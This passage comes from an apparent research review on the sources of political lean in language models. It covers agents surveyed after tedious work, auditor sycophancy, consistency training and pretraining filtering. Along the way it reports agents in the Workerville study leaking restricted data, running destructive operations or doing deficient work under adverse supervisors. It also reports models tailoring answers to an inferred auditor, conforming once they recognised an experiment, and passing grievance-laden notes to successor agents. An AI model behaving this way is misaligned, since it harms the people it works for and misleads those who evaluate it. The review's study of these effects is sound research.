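Luo and colleagues' event test gives a rough idea of how many facts leaked this way. Talkie showed knowledge of 0.3% of events after its cutoff before post-training, and 0.9% once post-trained. But its score on events before the cutoff rose from 8.8% to 53.3%, so most of the increase on later events probably comes from getting better at answering questions rather than from facts it learned from Claude. It is unknown whether Claude's judgements also changed Talkie's opinions. Asking the base model and the post-trained version the same moral questions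 would help settle this.

### The cost in general ability

Levine and colleagues report that Talkie performs similarly to its twin on language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge and on average. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap. They suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects explain the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on machine-scanned old books reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

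Luo and colleagues compared the historical models with two modern ones on multiple-choice tests. One has school science questions. Another asks how an everyday situation is likely to continue, and they also had Claude rewrite part of it in older prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Base model | Parameters | Science | Everyday situations | Same, in older prose |
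|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but does only slightly better. However, Qwen's lead over Talkie on everyday situations shrinks from 15 points to less than 2 when the situations are described in older prose, so part of Talkie's apparent weakness is unfamiliarity with modern English.

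These figures are of little use for estimating how much removing political writing alone would harm a model, because the cutoff also removed computing, most of modern science and all text that was digital from the start. Removing a single subject would change far fewer things at once, but it can be harder to do. Yakura and colleagues consider training Talkie further on text up to 1950, with one version that never encounters the Second World War. They conclude that a filter could not produce the corpus for that version, because nearly everything written in those years refers to the war. Someone would have to construct the text instead.

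## AI agents that took up the language of labour politics under tedious work

The historical models differ from modern ones in their training text. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) varied working conditions instead of training. They gave copies of three finished commercial models the same job under better or worse conditions, then surveyed the models' political attitudes. The models worked as agents, carrying out a task over several steps instead of answering a single question, and received no political instructions.

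The idea for the research came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find*, a few agents there had posted about Marxism, and other agents had heavily upvoted the posts. The usual explanation was that models learn from left-leaning academic writing. Nguyen suspected that the agents' working conditions might matter too, since they do a great deal of work and get none of the reward.

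### Worker C

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four, and that its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things independently:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision |
| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or skewed towards a human-operated system |
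| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No consequences mentioned, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

In the tedious version of the work, the manager rejected adequate summaries, saying only that they still did not fully meet the rubric. Agents learned about the pay after they had finished. The four factors make 32 combinations, so the 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro average 115 per combination.

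Every agent then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much it agreed with statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy, and what companies owe their AI models. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

### How large the shift was

Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The difference was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. "Society needs radical restructuring" gained the most support of the statements used to measure this.

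Hall, Imas and Nguyen also give a standardised effect, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). The largest effect was −0.6, for Sonnet, which is medium to large by convention. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet agent from the tedious condition would express less faith in the system than one from the easy condition about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

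A shift of a few per cent can be a "medium to large" effect because effect size is measured against the spread of scores, which is small when copies of one model answer alike. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 of a point, the standard deviation of its scores was only half a point. The same shift would probably look small in a human survey, because answers from any sample of people vary far more than repeated samples from one model, as Bose (2026) notes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

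Only Sonnet's attitudes shifted on other subjects. After tedious work it was more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to agree that AI companies should treat their models fairly. It had started out as the least progressive of the three, so the other two may have had less room to shift in that direction. Some of the findings may also be due to chance. Six attitudes, four factors and three models make 72 comparisons, and three or four of those would pass the usual significance test by luck. The result on legitimacy is unlikely to be one of them, because it did not depend on a single model.

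Neither pay nor the manager's manner made a big difference to the agents' answers. Agents told that a coin flip had decided their pay answered much like those on equal pay, which counts against Nguyen's original suspicion about unrewarded work.

"Overwork" only loosely describes the tedious condition, which did make a difference but combined extra rounds of work with unfair rejection, useless feedback and a longer conversation before the survey. Hall also mentions, in an interview with Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that the other agents received more praise. The study had no condition with six rounds of sensible corrections, which would have been just as repetitive without being arbitrary.

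### Tweets, opinion pieces and the word "Marxist"

"Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished tweets and opinion pieces written in the tedious condition from those written in the easy one. A rare word can top such a list if the other group hardly uses it. Agents writing an opinion piece also had to express some opinion, and they had little to write about except the session they had just finished. One line that Lichtenberg quotes, "We are not just disposable code", is a complaint about how AI is treated and doesn't express any particular economic doctrine.

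Futurism, a technology news site, nevertheless reported that overworked agents become more likely to "spout Marxist theories". A commentary in the Indian news outlet The Wire objects that Marxism is a systematic account of capital accumulation, labour relations and crises, and can't be reduced to complaints about overwork. The objection is fair, because a social democrat who does not accept Marx's theory of value could still support unions, redistribution and the restructuring of society, and the survey would not distinguish that person from a Marxist.

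Hall also overstated the result in the interview with Gilson, where he said that the overworked agents adopted the persona of a typical Reddit user who is very sceptical of American capitalism. That might describe Sonnet, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini did not become noticeably more critical of inequality or more favourable to redistribution.

### Notes passed to later agents

An agent normally retains nothing from a session once it ends, so developers often have agents write what they have learned in a file that later agents read. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, which they call preliminary, Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether the shift could pass to new agents through such notes. After the work, each agent wrote two or three paragraphs for a future copy of itself that would be working in a different setting. New agents then received these notes and did the easy version of the job.

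On average, agents given notes from tedious sessions gave more radical answers than agents given notes from easy ones, although their own work had gone smoothly. Yet the notes were rarely political and mostly described working conditions. In one, Gemini advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal, but also to "simply execute the task as given" if there were none.

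The mixture formula predicts something like this, even if nothing inside the model has changed, because a note about arbitrary rules adds another passage to the prompt that resembles workers' writing. A blocklist of political terms would miss most of these notes. Deleting every mention of frustration might stop the effect, but it would also delete warnings that a later agent could use, such as a note that a particular manager rejects good work.

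### Three explanations

Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that the agents were role-playing. They think tedious work leads a model to adopt the persona of people who do such work, whose complaints and politics are in its training data. They do not claim that the agents are conscious. Training data does contain accounts of such work. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in training data, reproduces one about a woman in the Philippines who goes from one short factory contract to the next. She sometimes works 16 hours at a stretch, and one job had a quota of 6,000 plastic lids a day.

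Some critics accept the role-play explanation but object to "preference drift", the researchers' term for the change. A reader commenting under Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* argues that the model detects a familiar pattern, a frustrated worker under a bad manager, and completes it. The reader adds that human class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence, which the agents lack. The term matters in practice because "drift" suggests a lasting change in the agent, whereas a persona prompted by a conversation should disappear when the conversation ends, unless someone passes on the notes.

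Two of the results are hard to explain with the persona account. Workers who are underpaid or threatened with dismissal are at least as common in writing about labour as workers whose reports are repeatedly rejected, but unequal pay had little effect. This may be because agents were told about pay only once, while the rejections filled most of the session. A persona's traits should also shift together. Someone who wants society restructured because of bad working conditions would probably support unions too, but only Sonnet showed that combination.

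Alternatively, the agents may have worked out what the experiment was about and supplied the expected result. The researchers found clear signs in their writing that some agents recognised they were being studied. Another reader suggested the set-up probably "smells" like an experiment, especially with a political survey at the end.

Bose shows how strong such an effect can be. Bose repeated a classic conformity test, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the others. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the group's wrong one. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case.

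Hall, Imas and Nguyen never named their experiment to the agents, so it is closer to the version in which gpt-oss-120B didn't conform. Bose has not yet tested whether a model can infer the purpose from the situation alone. But the coin flip gave any agent that wanted to please the researchers an even plainer cue to complain about inequality, and the answers barely changed. Guessing the purpose may have contributed to the results, but it explains their pattern no better than the persona account does.

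The most mundane possible explanation is that rejection makes all of a model's later answers more negative. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context can alter some of an agent's decisions even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. This would explain the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose answers expressed somewhat less faith in the system but no more support for the rest of a labour programme. It fits less well with the finding that a curt manager made little difference. The agents were not simply choosing lower numbers, since agreement with "Society needs radical restructuring" rose. However, the survey asked only about politics, economics and the treatment of AI, so it did not test whether the agents would also be more negative about unrelated subjects, such as films.

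Small changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations, because they lead to different predictions:

| Change | Worker persona | Guessing the purpose | General negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add questions on unrelated subjects, such as films | No shift on these | No shift on these | Less favourable answers |
| Give a false purpose, such as a test of memory | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |
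| Put the rejections in a word game instead of a job | Shift shrinks | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |

None of these requires training a model. The explanations could also each be partly right, or right for different models.

### Whether actions change as well

A survey answer does no harm by itself, but Hall, Imas and Nguyen worry that an agent with a lower opinion of the system might shirk or sabotage its work, or judge insurance claims and job applications differently. They did not test this. In June 2026 Hall told Gilson that the link to behaviour had yet to be studied, and gave the example of an agent that summarises the news. The lab has since funded a round of six-week projects, including tests of AI agents at work. *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026) introduces the projects. No independent team appears to have repeated the original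 experiment, and newer models have replaced all three that it used.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the largest related study of agents' actions, put six models through 210 workplace tasks in a simulated office and recorded whether the agents leaked restricted information, carried out destructive operations or did deficient work. Under neutral conditions, agents did at least one of these in 26.7% of sessions. Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised the rate by 42.7 percentage points. Replacing a memory file that encouraged caution with one full of resentment, conspiracy stories and precedents for acting first raised it by 33.5 points.

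These effects are much larger than a few per cent of a survey scale, but the treatment was also much blunter. The adverse supervisor told the agent to skip approvals or disclose restricted material, so an agent that obeyed would do harm even without a grievance. Obedience could also explain why the supervisor mattered so much here, whereas Hall, Imas and Nguyen found that a manager's manner hardly mattered, because their curt manager did not ask for anything improper.

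Agents also do not always respond to working conditions as people do, so an agent that writes like a disgruntled employee may not behave like one. When Luo, Mao and colleagues gave agents with resentful memories a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, harmful behaviour rose by a further 14.5 points. They point out that no theory of workplace resentment predicts this. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) likewise found that agents estimating account balances responded differently from human auditors, both to pressure from superiors and clients and to incentives.

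### Training with and without writing about labour

Hall, Imas and Nguyen varied the agents' situation, but every agent running on a given model had the same training. Even a perfect replication therefore could not show that labour history or socialist theory in the corpus causes the effect. Their explanation in terms of training data is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

To test it, a developer would train two models from scratch in the same way, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without writing about labour, and give both the same post-training. Both would then do the easy and the tedious work. The contribution of the removed writing is:

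Contribution = (E₁ − T₁) − (E₀ − T₀)

E and T are the average legitimacy scores after easy and tedious work, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the models trained with and without the writing. Suppose tedious work lowers the score by 0.3 in the model trained with the writing and by 0.1 in the other. The writing would then account for 0.2 of the 0.3. Comparing the two drops is better than comparing only the scores after tedious work, because removing the writing could also change a model's answers after easy work.

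If the full model showed an effect as large as Sonnet's and removing the labour writing halved it, about 350 sessions for each of the four averages would be enough to detect the change four times out of five. That is 1,400 sessions in total, fewer than Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran. Training the models would cost much more than running the sessions, and one pair of models would not be enough, because two training runs can differ by chance. The comparison also needs a third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, to show that losing the labour writing mattered and not just losing text. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

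A positive result would show that the writing matters, but not how. A model trained without it would have less material both for adopting a worker's persona and for inferring what the researchers expected. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would have to run the false-purpose version of the experiment on both models.

A null result would be harder to interpret. Labour history is difficult to remove completely, and any remaining documents could still dominate after five or six rejections, much as the union organisers' writing did in the worked example. The developer might also have removed the wrong thing. Hall guesses that the agents draw on Reddit users complaining about late-stage capitalism, and a corpus stripped of Marx, strike histories and union newspapers would still contain those complaints. Training separate models, one without the theory, one without the history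 and one without the complaints, would show which of them matters, but would require more training runs.

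## What later training adds to or corrects in a model's politics

The models that Hall, Imas and Nguyen gave tedious work had all been through post-training, so their politics could have come from the pretraining corpus, post-training, or both. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much each contributes. If most of a chatbot's political lean came from post-training, removing political documents from the corpus would do little to change it.

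### Base models and tuned models

Early comparisons suggested that post-training moves models to the left. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. According to Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, that study found that base models started further to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, which scored left of centre, and to a few base models, which scored near the centre. But the base models answered so incoherently that Rozado treated their scores as inconclusive. Random answers to a balanced questionnaire produce a score near the middle, so a base model can look centrist because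 it cannot answer the questions coherently.

Newer studies find that models already lean in the same direction before post-training. In Lerner and Yvon's test with party manifestos, base models and their post-trained versions ranked the parties in nearly the same way. The effects of differences in pretraining can also survive later stages. Waight and colleagues' copies of Llama still expressed different views of the Chinese government after identical post-training.

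Post-training still seems to strengthen some political preferences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Potter and colleagues (2024) in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after post-training.

These findings are compatible, because post-training can strengthen a political lean without adding any political content. Suppose a base model supports rent control in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. On a scale from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour), it scores 0.2. Post-training then teaches the model to answer consistently, so it gives its more likely answer every time and its score rises to 1.0. A before-and-after comparison would show a large shift to the left, although no post-training example mentioned rent and the direction came entirely from the pretraining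 corpus.

### Reward models that learned to prefer true statements

Post-training can also change the direction of a model's political lean. In a common form of preference training, a reward model scores possible answers, and the assistant learns to write answers that score well. Any lean in the reward model can therefore pass to the assistant. Fulay and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models for such a lean, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. All three had been trained on human preferences, and they gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

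The people who supplied those preferences may have had political preferences too. The team therefore trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four data sets, from which they first removed the few examples with political content. The data sets covered everyday facts, science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, and questions designed to draw out false answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

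The results by topic don't fit that well with the idea that left-leaning statements are more often true. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions but favoured the right on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxes, and facts about science don't settle any of these questions.

Writing style doesn't explain much of the lean either. Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program on three-word sequences, which could pick up stylistic habits but little else, and it reproduced the lean on only one of the four data sets. They suggest that the models may have learned political associations during pretraining. A reward model that learns to favour textbook-like writing might then also favour the opinions that tend to appear in such writing on the web. If so, the lean appeared during post-training but depended on associations from the pretraining data.

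The experiment has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 may have written better statements for the left than for the right, and the largest Pythia model tested had only 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a political lean can emerge from apparently nonpolitical training, but not how much of a current chatbot's lean arose that way.

### How current chatbots score

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning arguments once. Its answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both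 sides in the rest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers, twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. In The Decoder's view, xAI's Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their output. The same may be true of Arya, which would fit the view that a lean from pretraining is hard to cover up.

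The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right is too simple, because some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. That is a reasonable defence of one-sided answers on some topics, but not on tax rates or health insurance, where people who agree on the facts can still want different policies.

Users see much the same pattern. Republicans and Democrats who assessed 24 models in the Stanford study found Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The *Post*'s test found the same extremes a year later. The slant varied by subject. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions.

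Tests outside the United States place models closer to the centre. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They used the parties' votes and experts' ratings of the parties to work out how voting records correspond to positions on an economic and a cultural axis, then placed the models on those axes. The models were mostly centre-left. On the Dutch motions, they were close to progressive parties on economics but nearer to moderate Christian parties on culture.

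Most of these models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model that tends to approve whatever it is given would also resemble the parties that vote for the most motions, whatever their ideology. A Danish test avoided the first problem by using the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that a candidate-matching quiz from the 2022 election placed the most popular chatbots in the centre or to the left of it.

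The developers' own evaluations are more favourable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is of little use for judging those that do.

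Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs of opposing requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without their usual standing instructions, which could have affected their scores.

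Using Claude as the grader doesn't seem to have determined the result, since GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs checked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when the two disagreed, Claude was often stricter about pairs in which both sides got help but one answer was more persuasive.

Newer models have since replaced several of those in these tests, and no independent test of the newest ones seems to have appeared yet.

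### One model, several scores

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models and added a test of their own. For 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, a model receives the same instruction about each, and a judge looks for differences in tone, caveats and framing. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack two religions, for example, it wrote ten points against Christianity but declined "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a milder critique. They call the resulting score sentiment consistency. Four models took both tests and the *Post*'s:

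| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (*Post*) | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |

"Bias" here includes both the opinions a model volunteers and how it treats people who have already chosen a side. A developer can improve one without changing the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini are almost equally willing to help both sides, but they answer open political questions very differently. Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers half as often as GPT-5.5 but was far less even-handed.

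The format of the question also affects models' answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers depending on whether and how the prompt forced them to choose an option, and different ones again when they could write freely. Gemini is another example. Version 2.5 Flash had one of the two most left-leaning scores among six models when it had to choose answers on the political compass, but version 3.1 Pro usually gave both sides when the *Post* let it write freely. Some of the difference may come from changes between versions.

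Wording and language can also change a model's answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly international disputes. The researchers rephrased the questions, reversed them, added arguments for one or both sides, and translated them. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. Translation had the strongest effect, and models tended to support the country whose language the question was in. The facts of a dispute are the same in Greek and Turkish, which suggests that this effect comes from the pretraining corpus, where different people wrote the text in each language.

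### Answers for an imagined auditor

A questionnaire also contains clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three sets of political questions and varied only the sentence before each question. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. The matching sentence about a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

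Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to guess which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When given no information about the person's identity, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. In a separate test, 94% of their descriptions of the asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how a model adapts to an academic it expects to be left-leaning.

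The shift is large and hard to dispute, but the conclusion about ordinary audits is less certain. A model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a Republican would. The models' guesses about the asker don't rule this out, because a model that rates the Democratic answer as more plausible may for that reason predict that others want it too.

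Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest right, as one would expect if they were adapting to the asker. The correlation was 0.80, but with six models it would need to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the Republican sentence moved all the models to roughly the same position, those that started further left would have moved further whatever caused the shift.

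The study's control described the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" instead of leaving them unnamed. Answers to the 30 most partisan questions then moved right by only about 7% as much as they did for a conservative Republican. If the lean came from assuming that the asker was an academic, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of it. Most of the default lean therefore seems to be real, even though one sentence can reverse it.

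OpenAI found what looks like the opposite asymmetry, with angrily liberal prompts affecting its models' objectivity more than angrily conservative ones. Both results could follow from the same starting point, because OpenAI measured how far the models ended up from neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far they moved. If a model starts slightly left of neutral, a liberal prompt pushes it further away, while a conservative prompt first has to bring it back through neutral.

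Another flaw in the political compass is that agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to 20, by Törnberg and Schimmel's count. A model that agreed with everything would score on the right, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain why models usually score on the left.

A questionnaire also cannot show how a model handles other people's political writing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political slant. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, a mistake that would not obviously be expected from a left-leaning reader. They were also poor at recognising extremes, with 19.2% accuracy on far-left content and 2.0% on far-right content.

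### Correcting a lean without removing text

Written rules are the simplest correction. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, in words that supporters would recognise as their own. The company puts these rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A model can only give the best case for each side if it has learned how that side argues, so removing socialist or libertarian writing from the corpus would make this rule harder to follow.

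Rules given only in the prompt can make a model less helpful. In the study of users' perceptions, an instruction to be neutral made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and users were more satisfied. But when Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's published instructions on their own, sentiment consistency rose while helpfulness fell at about the same rate. The instructions made the answers more alike partly by making them more cautious.

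Preference training builds the rules into the model. The developer writes down a desired trait, has the model produce answers, and rewards those that fit the trait best. One trait Anthropic has used is answering in a way that does not let anyone identify the model as liberal or conservative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar aim for all of Claude Fable 5.1's post-training, which steers the model towards the values in a written constitution. The results depend on the judge that scores the answers, and Fulay and colleagues' reward models show that a judge can have a political lean that nobody intended.

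Phan and colleagues' consistency training tries to define fair treatment more exactly. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer on each topic. Qwen then wrote its own answers, and Gemini rated each from 1 (close to the left-leaning reference) to 5 (close to the right-leaning one). Ratings of 3 earned the most. Because a model could reach 3 by avoiding the question, a second rating measured how useful the answer was, and the two were multiplied:

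Reward = balance × usefulness

For half of the prompts, even a perfectly balanced answer received no reward if it was unhelpful. For the other half, the reward depended only on how directly and fully the answer helped. Both kinds of training are needed, because rewarding balance alone encourages the model to hedge, and rewarding help alone encourages it to argue whatever the user wants by any rhetorical means.

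With GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of Gemini, training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and the corresponding score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both were higher than those of any commercial model tested. That comparison favors Qwen because, unlike the other models, it had trained on the same list of rhetorical faults that the judge used. Anthropic's set of paired requests is a better test because its wording differs substantially from the training prompts. Qwen's score on it rose from 82% to 98%.

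What the method treats as neutral depends on Gemini. If Gemini's right-leaning references were milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would lean left, and the method would train Qwen to treat that point as balanced. The topics were also American or Western. Phan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would agree on.

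### How far a correction holds

Consistency training changed Qwen's default voice but left in place everything it had learned from political text. The team used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Qwen's choices between policy proposals moved only somewhat towards the centre. In the mixture formula, post-training mostly changes the weights of the different types of writer, not the model's ability to write as each of them.

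A strong enough prompt can therefore bring a suppressed voice back. If post-training cuts the weight of the invented union organisers from 5% to 0.1%, but each passage about pointless work still favours them by a factor of 15, their weight rises to 1.5% after one passage, 18% after two and 77% after three, so the correction only delays the change. Real models probably shift more slowly, as Bigelow and colleagues' experiment suggests, and developers can also train them on the kinds of prompt that cause the shift. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models were both less biased on average and less easily swayed by charged language.

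Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most of the seven chatbots given political quizzes had safeguards against taking political positions, but these were easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, and Phan and colleagues mostly tested single questions, so their scores don't show whether a model stays balanced during a long argument with a partisan user or hours of work as an agent.

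Fair treatment of American parties may not extend to other conflicts either. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the names of the two countries. A judge scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Every model's answers differed more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some of the inconsistency is noise, since rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the answers noticeably, but swapping the countries added 1.24 points beyond that. None of these models had received consistency training on such conflicts, so the result shows what ordinary post-training leaves uncorrected, but not whether consistency training would fail there.

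Further training can also undo a correction. Rozado used light fine-tuning to move a model to chosen positions on the political spectrum, and Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's positions on unrelated topics by training it on only 200 answers about economics. A company can control who trains its model further if it keeps the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model like Qwen can train it further.

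## Experiments that remove a subject before training

Filtering the corpus before pretraining should be harder to undo than a correction in post-training, because the model was never trained on the removed text. Researchers have tested filtering mainly on dangerous and offensive material, and it works very well for dangerous knowledge.

### Dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of the biology most relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents on the subject and some without.

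Their filter has two stages. First, a blocklist flags every document that contains at least two of its technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged about 8.4% of pretraining documents. A small classifier then checks only those documents and returns the harmless ones to the corpus. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

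Most of the filtering relied on the blocklist alone. The team removed every blocklisted document from the main pretraining corpus for both filtered models. They used the classifier for only one of the models, and only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

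The team tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a subject. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

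The filtered models were also hard to teach the subject later. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with only post-training safeguards. Further training even on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

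Filtering's main limit is that a model can still use information in its prompt. When the team put a research abstract in the prompt and asked about it, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put such text in the prompt.

This limit matters more for politics, because users paste in political articles and assistants find them on the web. The resistance to retraining may also be weaker, because political texts such as the *Communist Manifesto* are free to download. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have trouble obtaining good training text, and note that the documents and questions came from a project that cost over $200,000.

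### Writing about AI

Knowing how a virus spreads is different from habitually taking one side in an argument. *Alignment Pretraining* is the closest anyone has come to removing a worldview. It tested whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

The researchers removed documents that mention AI, again with a blocklist. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to flag a document on their own. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "manipulates". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of hostile machines, and accepted many false alarms to do so. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course in professional networking, but also includes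 a guest saying that humans would be in permanent conflict with any equally intelligent species.

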